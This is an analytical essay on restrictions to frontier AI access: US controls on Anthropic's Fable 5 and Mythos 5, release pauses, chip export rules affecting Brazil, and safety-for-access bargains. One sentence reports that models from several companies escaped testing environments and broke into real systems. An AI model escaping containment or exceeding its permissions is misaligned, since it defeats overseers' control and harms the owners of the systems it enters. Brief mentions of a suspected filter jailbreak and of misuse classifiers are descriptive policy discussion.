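The government's letter didn't explain its security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's filters. The evidence Anthropic had heard about was essentially that someone had asked the model to read a program and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

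Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. But if its description is accurate, an attacker and a hospital administrator might type the same request, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Anthropic also said that many users had complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad, although the government apparently considered them too weak.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after a 19-day absence. ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reported that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations.

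The department attached conditions, under which Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on how it releases future models. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

### A voluntary system that companies obey

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the federal government had vetted these partners, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government who they were. The company objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". The government approved a wide release about 12 days later.

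Both episodes followed an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It directed security agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a framework under which developers could volunteer unreleased models for review. The order expressly said it created no compulsory licence. Just Security argued that the order couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

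In practice, companies seem to treat the framework as compulsory. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only, pointing out that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a liberal think tank that distrusts Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June, and that think tank is friendlier to the technology industry.

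The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. A foreign ministry that asks for a model and gets no answer therefore can't tell whether to complain to the company or to the administration.

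### The November pause

Anthropic itself imposed the latest restriction. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", meaning its filters. Anthropic also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Over the summer, models from several companies had escaped from their testing environments, and some had broken into real systems.

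Existing customers can keep using their current models during the pause. Vetted security teams can also apply for the strongest models, because the verification programme that Anthropic expanded in October covers new models as they arrive. The pause cuts off people who want a new model for purposes other than security, such as medical research or teaching, and security staff who can't pass the vetting.

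Amodei called such delays costly, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than Amodei's description suggests, though the rise doesn't show that the company paused for commercial reasons. Investors may have expected a bigger loss from a disaster than from a short delay.

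### What has the delay bought?

The safety case for withholding a model depends on how defenders use the extra time. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that is right, defenders' head start will end between December 2026 and June 2027. The most useful measure of its success would be the number of important flaws for which users have installed patches by the time attackers can find the flaws. Finding 10,000 flaws is a good start, but attackers can still discover any that remain unpatched.

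On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools. People who favour restrictions can reasonably cite this as evidence that attackers adopt whatever AI they can get. The agency also found that attackers were using cheap open models or buying illegally resold access, so the restrictions on the best American models hadn't stopped them. Nobody knows how much worse the attacks would have been if Mythos had gone on general sale in April.

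The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This weakens the complaint that hospitals abroad are defenceless without Mythos. A network with one overworked administrator would probably gain more from a second administrator, reliable backups and prompt updates than from Mythos. It would still lose the benefit of a model that could check its locally written software, but that loss is smaller than the publicity around Mythos might suggest.

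### When is a three-month delay worth it?

Nobody has good estimates of the harm that a delay prevents, but it is possible to calculate how much harm it would have to prevent. A delay breaks even when:

reduction in the chance of the harm × size of the harm = benefit lost during the delay

Suppose a developer postpones the general release of a model like Mythos by three months. Anthropic says the worldwide cost of cybercrime is hard to estimate but might be around $500 billion a year. If defenders could use the model to prevent 2% of that, they would save $10 billion a year, so the delay would cost $2.5 billion. Now suppose the developer fears a single attack costing $100 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that attack by more than 2.5 percentage points, for example from 6% to 3%.

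The delay costs much less if the developer gives the model to vetted defenders in the meantime. If they get 80% of the total benefit, as in the last column below, the delay costs $0.5 billion.

| Cost of the attack | Reduction needed if nobody has access | Reduction needed if vetted defenders have access |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 10 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 2.5 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
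| $1 trillion | 0.25 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |

A developer that gives more defenders early access has a better case for making everyone else wait, until approving another organisation adds more risk of a leak than protection.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If attackers have a 40% chance of getting an equally good model elsewhere during the three months, the delay can work only in the other 60% of cases. Without early access for defenders, it would then have to lower the chance of the $100 billion attack by about 4.2 percentage points in those cases to break even. The delay also has to prevent the attack rather than postpone it, and the same attack can still happen in the fourth month if nobody repairs anything in the first three.

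Counting the benefit in dollars also undervalues what poor countries gain. A cancelled operation in Malawi adds very little to the global cost of cybercrime, but it matters as much to the patient as one in Germany. If a tenth of the $10 billion would go to poor countries, and each dollar there counts five times as much because it does more good, the cost of the delay rises from $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion. The break-even threshold for the $100 billion attack then rises from 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

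Anthropic's November pause needs a stronger justification than this, because it covers general-purpose models. If a new model would be worth $40 billion a year more to its users than the models already on sale, a three-month pause would cost them $10 billion. To justify that cost, the pause would have to lower the chance of a $100 billion attack by 10 percentage points, or of a $1 trillion disaster by one point. A filter that reliably blocked only the dangerous uses would cost far less than holding back the whole model, but Amodei's reason for the pause is that the filters aren't good enough yet.

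For a trillion-dollar disaster, the required reduction in risk is so small that almost any delay seems worthwhile. A developer could use the same calculation to justify another three months, and then another. But each extra delay is likely to achieve less than the last, because defenders tend to fix the most important flaws first and competitors catch up in the meantime. A developer that wants to extend a delay should therefore have to justify it again.

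### Safety, money or national advantage?

The calculation assumes that restrictions are meant to prevent harm. Leicht expects access to frontier models to become scarce for other reasons. One is distillation, training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. A developer that spends billions on research can't easily earn it back if a competitor copies the results in six months. Another is that developers don't have enough chips to serve everyone. Leicht also thinks that once the US government controls access, it will use that control as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations.

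These reasons would exclude different people, and different events should bring each restriction to an end.

| Reason for the restriction | Who would lose access | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Users the provider can't trust with a dangerous ability | Better filters, repaired software, or equally capable models on general sale |
| Distillation | Possible competitors and anyone who might resell access to them | A reliable way to detect copying |
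| Shortage of chips | Customers who pay least | More data centres |
| American advantage | Countries that Washington wants to pressure or keep behind | A change of policy |

The June order doesn't look much like a pure misuse control. It applied only to foreigners, although an American criminal could also have exploited a dangerous failure in Fable's filters. And if GPT-5.5 really could do the same things, suspending Fable 5 gave the world little protection. But the Commerce Department was using export law, which is about foreigners, so the order's scope may reflect the powers available more than the motive. The government also lifted the order after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, as one would expect if safety was the main concern. Officials most likely had a real security worry and used a tool designed to protect national advantage. It is hard to be more certain because, as Zafar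 (2026) complained in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, they never publicly explained why they had imposed the controls.

Project Glasswing looks more like a real misuse control. Anthropic chose partners whose software many people depend on, gave them free credits and added foreign organisations within two months. But in announcing the project, Anthropic also argued that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) similarly combines a case for slowing down with a warning that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A shortage of chips may also have played a part, since a company that can't serve everyone gives up less by holding a model back. Leicht reports that Anthropic was so short of computing capacity that it was looking for space in a competitor's data centres.

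*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, written by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI, warns about the commercial side of government access. A company that Washington treats as a trusted partner may win government contracts and an advantage over its competitors. The government can also more easily shape what each company offers, and to whom, if companies negotiate alone. Hurel thinks a shared standard would make this pressure easier to resist.

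### Depending on decisions in Washington

Losing Fable 5 for nineteen days did limited direct harm, especially as Anthropic's other models stayed available. The greater harm is that foreign users now know they can lose access to a model. A hospital that builds its appointment system or security checks around one American model has to plan for losing it on a Friday evening, as customers did on 12 June.

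RUSI expects more governments to want their own models as a result. The European Commission had recently proposed a package of measures for technological independence, and a group of British companies had announced what they called a fully sovereign frontier model. Latin America has Latam-GPT and Southeast Asia has SEA-LION, both built for the languages and needs of their regions. These projects began for many reasons. Few are likely to match the best American models, but a country may reasonably prefer a weaker model that it controls.

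Others will turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. If the June order persuaded even a few thousand organisations to leave hosted models, it would have the presumably unintended effect of reducing providers' chances of noticing misuse. Any safety gained in the 19 days might not make up for that.

Leicht suggests that American allies offer data centres cheap electricity in return for a contractual guarantee of access to frontier models. A company that broke the contract would lose the power supply to an expensive data centre. But a contract with Anthropic or Microsoft doesn't bind the Commerce Department, which could still order the company to restrict access. Leicht replies that the companies would lobby hard against any order that endangered their investments. That is plausible for a country with several large data centres, but a country that can't reliably power its own hospitals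 couldn't offer such a deal.

### What would a fair procedure look like?

Even when a restriction is well justified, someone has to decide who gets access. AI companies currently set their own rules for customers, and the US government applies a classified test to models. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

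Publishing the criteria would be the easiest improvement. RUSI contrasts the American framework with the EU's AI Act, whose rules on when officials may demand information about a model or test it are public. The American secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly approves the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, as a trusted partner before an election. Either party could at least go to court or to the press, while a hospital abroad that lost its access would have far less influence.

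To address the objection that published criteria would help criminals write convincing applications, a provider could keep its methods of detecting abuse secret while publishing what evidence it wants, who decides and how long the decision may take. Banks similarly tell customers which documents they need to open an account without revealing which transactions will trigger an investigation.

A right of appeal can restore access to honest applicants who were wrongly rejected, but it can also admit more attackers. Suppose 200,000 organisations apply for an advanced security model and 200 of them are fronts for attackers. If vetting rejects 95% of the fronts and 5% of the honest applicants, it lets 10 fronts through and turns away 9,990 honest organisations. Small hospitals with unfamiliar paperwork would probably be overrepresented among those turned away. If everyone who is rejected appeals,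 and reviewers accept 80% of the honest applicants and 10% of the fronts, then 7,992 more honest organisations gain access, but the number of fronts with access rises from 10 to 29.

An appeal is therefore worth having only if the reviewers learn something the first check missed. They could call the hospital's health ministry, or start the applicant on a lower tier and watch how it uses the model. A national cybersecurity agency could also hold one approved account and scan software for every hospital in the country. The provider would have far fewer organisations to vet, and the hospital wouldn't need to prove that it already had good security. ENISA or the national agencies could do this for European hospitals, but only if they had access themselves.

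Time limits would keep temporary restrictions from becoming permanent by default. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the government restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto. A restriction might end after 90 days unless officials could show that the danger remained and that no comparable model was already on sale. If Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, the June order would not have met the second condition even when it was issued. An automatic end date is a reasonable risk for hosted models, which the provider can withdraw again, but it would be a bad rule for open weights.

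Agreeing on international standards could take years. RUSI proposes starting with a minimum that governments and companies could adopt now, including a common vocabulary for types of access and published criteria for what triggers a review.

The same demands apply to Anthropic's November pause. Amodei said that the filters didn't yet meet the standard that more capable models require, but Anthropic both sets that standard and decides when it has met it. It could publish two figures in advance: the share of dangerous requests that a filter must block and the share of legitimate ones that it may refuse by mistake. Without the second figure, the company could meet its standard by blocking nearly every security-related request, and a hospital still couldn't use the newly released model to repair its own software.

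## How do chip controls affect who can build and run AI?

An organisation that loses access to a hosted model can run an open-weight one instead, but only if it has the chips. Since 19 November 2026, buyers in Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries have needed American permission to import the most advanced chips. American companies that build data centres in those countries are exempt, so the rule may affect who owns AI infrastructure there more than who can use it.

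### Why compute is easier to control than code

Chips are harder to spread than datasets, training methods and model weights, which anyone who has them can copy at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties that make compute governance feasible. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Very few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

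These properties also make compute easy to share in measured amounts. A donor can give a university 100 chips for three months, check that it is using them for crop research, and end the grant if it isn't. A developer that releases an open-weight model can't limit, monitor, or end its use in this way.

Most AI compute is in very few countries. In a 2025 dataset of large AI clusters from the research group Epoch AI, the United States had about 75% of total computing performance and China about 15%. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the true shares could be rather different. Oxford researchers found in the same year that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies ran over 90% of the ones that other organisations could rent. Both counts predate the largest sites planned in the Gulf, but new sites there would do little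 for Africa or South America, which had almost no AI data centres.

### From worldwide caps to five countries

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to regulate chip sales to almost the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It covered advanced chips and the weights of some advanced closed models. Close allies could buy chips freely, countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none, and most others, including Brazil, faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027. *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the rule's aim as keeping AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted safety and security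 measures.

Exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. Days earlier, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Brazil could then import chips with little interference for 18 months.

Chinese companies that couldn't buy restricted chips could still rent access to them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet wasn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shanghai could therefore legally use a chip in Malaysia that it couldn't buy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" around the controls on physical chips.

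The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes much of this gap. It has two main parts:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China.
- Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs a licence, because the bureau thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up somewhere forbidden. The commerce secretary can add other countries.

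The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, and it took effect on publication, before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain a licence.

A "large amount" of remote computing means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, that many would take about a year to do 10²⁵ calculations, the size of training run that Sanders's bill covers. Linked data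 centres count as one, so operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among them.

### A Brazilian university buys a cluster

Suppose a university in São Paulo wants 1,000 H100s to train models in Portuguese and indigenous languages. It has the money, a building and a supplier, but the supplier now needs an American licence, which the US government can grant or refuse according to its own security and foreign policy interests. If approval takes six months, renting equivalent chips in the meantime at $2.50 an hour each would cost the university about $11 million.

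Once the cluster is running, the university must know who uses it. It could rent 100 chips to a Chinese company without reaching the limit, but it would need another licence to rent out 800.

An American company could build an identical cluster next door without the first licence, as long as the bureau receives monthly reports on the chips.

| | Brazilian-owned cluster in Brazil | US-owned cluster in Brazil |
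|---|---|---|
| Licence to bring in advanced chips? | Yes | No, with monthly reports |
| Licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies? | Yes | Yes |
| Licence to rent to a Brazilian university? | No | No |

The last row matters most to researchers. They can still use the best chips in Brazil, but it is now easier to rent them from an American company than to own them. That may be a small loss to someone who wants economic growth, but it is most of what worried people who want technological self-determination.

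Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, reports that Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing plans to spend about R$1 billion, a little under $200 million, on a public supercomputer that may need thousands of advanced chips. The project is meant to reduce dependence on foreign infrastructure, but the government could now choose a supplier, set aside the money and still have to wait for US approval. Public buyers are not exempt from the country licence, and it is unclear whether small buyers are. The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, but the new rule removed several of its exceptions, apparently including this one.

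It is unclear why Brazil is on the list. Queiroz points out that the bureau names no Brazilian company and gives no evidence of diversion there. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) gives a project at the port of Pecém, in the state of Ceará, as the most likely explanation. Souza's *Data center no Brasil* likewise explains the rule by pointing to the Ceará data centre of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, and argues that the rule targets the computing that Brazil hopes to sell abroad.

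If ByteDance is the reason for the country licence, the licence is poorly targeted. The remote-access control already covers large-scale use by Chinese companies, wherever the data centre is. But it exempts systems that recommend videos or products, so ByteDance might be able to rent chips to run TikTok's feed, while the university needs a licence to buy the same chips for research.

### What the sharing schemes offer

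Few universities need 1,000 chips all year. If 20 of them each need that many for two and a half weeks, they can share one cluster instead of buying 20 that sit idle most of the year. The European Union does this through EuroHPC, a partnership in which governments jointly fund supercomputers and give time on them to researchers and small companies. The European Commission also wants to help build as many as five much larger sites with about 100,000 chips each.

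Poorer regions have less computing power to pool. Cassava Technologies, an African company, announced plans in 2025 to install thousands of Nvidia chips in South Africa and several other African countries. This would give the region a local owner of computing power, but Cassava sells access commercially, so someone would still have to pay for universities to use it.

Cloud credits are quicker to provide because the data centre already exists. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a $100,000 credit buys 40,000 chip-hours, enough to run an eight-chip server for almost seven months. A small team could use it to adapt an open model to Chichewa, but not to train a frontier model. When the credit runs out, the team has to find more money or move its work, and the companies that provide credits know that the inconvenience of moving encourages teams to stay.

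In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed the most ambitious plan, a Global Fund on AI that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion. If the fund raised all of that and spent nothing on skills or data, it could buy about 75,000 chips at $40,000 each, including installation, or roughly 580 for each low- and middle-income country. A single American cluster, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips in early 2025. The fund would also rely on voluntary contributions, an approach that has left the Cali Fund almost empty.

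The US government has its own plan for spreading AI, which is to sell more American technology abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete American packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications, with help from federal lenders. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November rule, restates the country's commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". The two policies are more compatible than they seem, because American companies can sell computing to Brazilians from data centres in Brazil, where the US government knows which chips are installed. Such sales spread AI, but they are ordinary commerce rather than benefit sharing.

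Shared pools must also follow the remote-access control. The arms-embargoed countries include some of the world's poorest, such as Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An African pool could give a Sudanese company access to 100 chips without reaching the limit, and the company probably wouldn't ask for more. But the pool would need staff to check who owns the companies using it. A South American pool might put its cluster in Uruguay, which isn't on the list, and let Brazilians use it remotely from Brazil.

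### The case for controlling chips

Supporters of the controls mostly worry about China. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), writing that the most advanced American chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The bureau is concerned that companies in restricted countries could train or run models that help with weapons, espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation.

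The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and writes that some of those chips may have gone to China. A licence requirement lets officials check the buyer before the chips leave, but it doesn't stop a buyer who lies convincingly. In Brazil, it protects against diversion only if there is a risk of diversion there, which nobody has publicly shown.

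American policy has also been inconsistent. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for selling certain chips directly to China. It capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that selling Nvidia's H200 there gives China more high-end chips than it could otherwise obtain, which helps it build better frontier models. If Chinese companies can buy large numbers of H200s openly, stopping a few thousand from going through São Paulo achieves much less. A government could still reasonably sell older chips under supervision while stopping the best ones from leaking through Brazil.

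A second worry is training that nobody monitors. A cloud provider may notice a customer doing something alarming, but the owner of a private cluster may have nobody watching. This worry is a good reason to monitor large clusters, wherever they are, but a weaker reason to restrict small ones, because removing an open model's safety training takes so little computing that no plausible chip control would prevent it.

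The third worry applies to sharing as well as to sales. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing could worsen the competition that makes AI development less safe. In the race model described earlier, whether this happens depends on how close the newcomer gets to the leader. In the model's example, the leader has a 40% chance of avoiding disaster. If donors help a newcomer get twice as close to the leader as the runner-up was, that chance falls to 20%. If they help a newcomer that stays far behind both firms, the chance stays at 40%, because only the runner-up puts pressure on the leader.

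Brazil's planned supercomputer would be a harmless newcomer, because at $40,000 a chip its budget would buy at most 5,000 chips, a fortieth of what Colossus had in 2025. A European site with 100,000 chips would be more concerning, particularly if it hosted one well-funded company instead of hundreds of research groups. The UN's fund could raise the same concern only if it spent nearly all its money on one site, which its members would not accept.

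That comparison could go out of date. Sastry and colleagues list better algorithms and hardware among the main limits of compute governance, because they let developers do more with fewer chips. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years. The leaders would presumably be further ahead by then, so 3,000 chips still wouldn't make their users competitors at the frontier. But they might be enough to build something as dangerous as today's best models. A fixed limit of 760 H100s would then matter more for misuse than it does now.

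### Will buyers turn to China?

Critics reply that controls give other countries a reason not to rely on American chips. A ministry that has had to ask Washington for permission to buy chips will want a second supplier, and the obvious one is Chinese. If enough countries switch, the United States loses sales and the ability to see or influence what they do.

This threat is easy to exaggerate for chips themselves. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a small fraction of Nvidia's output, and Chinese developers wanted most of them. Buyers also risk American penalties. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using 3,000 Huawei chips, and her office withdrew the statement the next day. China's production will grow, so the threat should become more credible.

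Chinese cloud services and models are already a practical alternative. Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026) describes the rule as an attempt to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. In the same month, the newspaper reported that Chinese AI was spreading in Brazil, with government contracts and cloud prices 40% lower. A Brazilian firm that can't get its own cluster could turn to one of these services as easily as to an American one. The new rule makes it harder for a Chinese cloud company to use American chips, so the company might install Chinese chips instead. That could give Chinese chipmakers the foreign customers they have lacked.

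The critics have a stronger case about dependence, though removing the licence wouldn't end it. A country that bought 1,000 Nvidia chips freely would still need Nvidia's software, and new chips in about five years. But an owner can keep using its chips if the supplier cuts it off, while a customer who rents them loses access as soon as the provider ends the contract. That difference matters most to public services. The hospital network needs perhaps one server with eight chips to run an open model on its patients' records. It could buy that server without a country licence in Malawi but might need one in Brazil, even though eight H100s have about 1% of the computing power that counts as significant under the remote-access control.

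Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute governance. Requiring the country licence only for purchases above a minimum size would follow that advice. Repeat purchases would also need a limit, since smugglers can place many small orders. The Diffusion Rule's annual allowance shows that officials can write such a limit.

### Could the chips police themselves?

A government would have less reason to refuse a chip sale if it could check where the chips were and how they were being used. Sastry and colleagues described several ways to do this in 2024, when some were already in trials and others still needed basic research.

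Location checking is the closest to ready. A chip holds a secret key that proves its identity, and a trusted server measures how quickly the chip replies. If a chip replies to a server in São Paulo within ten milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light, so it can't be in China. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to track its chips' locations. Location checks could remove much of the need for the country licence, which is based on the fear that chips will leave Brazil. But they can't detect a Chinese company using the chips over the internet.

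Someone has to check what the chips are used for. A cloud provider already knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, which is enough to spot a very large training run. It is harder to tell what a customer is training without reading private data, and a customer can split a job among several providers. Methods for proving facts about a job without revealing its data are still mostly at the research stage. The operators of a shared pool of chips could start with ordinary measures, such as approving projects in advance and looking more closely at any that use over 500 chips.

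Chipmakers could also restrict what their products can do. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly. A chip that communicated quickly with the seven others in its server but slowly with chips elsewhere could still run a hospital's model well, but would be poorly suited to training a frontier model. Donors could give out such chips with less worry about creating competitors. The limit wouldn't prevent every misuse, since a criminal could still run many copies of a dangerous model on separate servers. Engineers also keep finding ways to train models over slower connections.

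The most powerful safeguard would be a chip that stopped working unless someone renewed its permission to run every few months. The seller could then disable chips it should not have sold, which no export licence can do. But it could also disable chips that a country's hospitals rely on during a trade dispute. Buyers already suspect that sellers have this kind of control. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in chips it sold there, and the company replied that its chips had no "kill switches" and shouldn't have any, partly because hackers could use them.

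Sastry and colleagues also discuss multiparty control, in which a risky training run needs approval from several parties. This could make renewable permission more acceptable. Brazil, the United States and a regional body might each hold a key, with any two able to keep the chips running. The United States then couldn't shut down the university's cluster alone, but it and the regional body could do so over Brazil's objection if both found the cluster was training something dangerous. The locks would have to be hard to remove even for an owner with physical access to the chip and plenty of time, and nobody has yet shown that engineers can build such locks.

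## Can access be traded for safety commitments?

A frontier state that restricts chips or models can also offer access to them in exchange for safety commitments. Under this approach, called conditional sharing, only states or firms that accept and keep the commitments receive benefits. For example, a country might get cheap access to a model if it inspects its data centres and stops smugglers from reselling chips. The bargain works only if the country gains more by accepting than by refusing and believes the benefits will continue.

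### What the proposals offer and demand

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy access to advanced models, or pay developers to make suitable ones, and distribute them to countries the market serves badly. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, similarly negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies. More speculatively, the paper suggests offering membership as a reward to countries that regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use.

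Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed Collaborative might have to exclude some states, because a model that can repair critical infrastructure can also help someone attack it. They also say membership would be a weak reward for countries that lack the engineers and infrastructure to use a frontier model.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a stronger penalty for refusing safety commitments. The United States and its allies would lead a group whose members commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits, and keeping dangerous systems out of non-members' hands. The benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier chips and software. Recipients could choose among subsidised models, help with adapting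 them, computing time, training and cash.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency with the same two tasks as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. The agency would decide which countries met the conditions for buying advanced chips. A country that failed to meet them could regain its supply by complying later.

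Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, looks at the bargain from the American side and distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Giving another country cheap access to a monitored model leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, while giving it a vote on how the United States uses its strongest models would change that balance. Justen thinks benefits might be enough to bring many states into a safety coalition, but probably not to persuade China to stop its most advanced work, because China would be giving up its own programme and relying on an adversary's promise.

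Some proposals would impose strict limits on AI development but barely describe what states would get in return. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a ban on AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ calculations to develop, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. The article on benefits is a single sentence that commits states to collaborate in good faith on distributing them, without specifying what each country would receive or how much.

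### When is it worth joining?

A country should join if:

benefit offered × chance that the supplier doesn't withdraw it − cost of compliance > outside option

The outside option, as in the seabed talks, is what the country can get without the deal.

Suppose access to frontier models is worth $100 million a year to a country. Complying with the safety commitments would cost it $15 million, mostly for regulators, audits and business that moves elsewhere, and the country sees a 20% chance that the supplier will withdraw access. The offer is then worth $80 million minus $15 million, or $65 million.

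If the country refuses, it will use open-weight models. Suppose a model loses half its value for every year it lags behind the frontier. Open weights a year behind are worth $50 million, so the country should join. If they are six months behind, they are worth about $71 million and it should refuse. The table shows how much the country gains or loses by joining.

| Lag of open weights | Value of open weights | 5% chance of withdrawal | 20% chance of withdrawal | 50% chance of withdrawal |
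|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $84 million | −$4 million | −$19 million | −$49 million |
| 6 months | $71 million | +$9 million | −$6 million | −$36 million |
| 12 months | $50 million | +$30 million | +$15 million | −$15 million |
| 24 months | $25 million | +$55 million | +$40 million | +$10 million |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, countries will probably make few commitments in exchange for access to models. A country that gladly signed a deal when the lag was a year may also abandon it when somebody releases a better open model.

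Suppliers can also offer cash or chips, which keep their value better. Cash is worth the same whatever models are released, so $20 million a year would close the $19 million gap in the top row. Chips may even gain value when a good open model is released, because the country needs chips to run it. That is a good reason for the proposals to centre the bargain on chips.

The condition is too strict for a country that can switch to open weights if it loses access, because that country risks only the difference in value between the two. If open weights lag by six months and the chance of withdrawal is 20%, the country would gain about $8 million by joining instead of losing $6 million. Keeping a backup ready therefore makes signing less risky for a government.

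A member has less to fear from cheating when open weights are closer to the frontier. Secretly ignoring the rules saves it $15 million a year. If open weights are a year behind, expulsion costs it $50 million a year, so cheating loses money when the chance of getting caught is above 30%. If they are three months behind, expulsion costs only about $16 million a year, and the chance of getting caught would have to be above roughly 94%.

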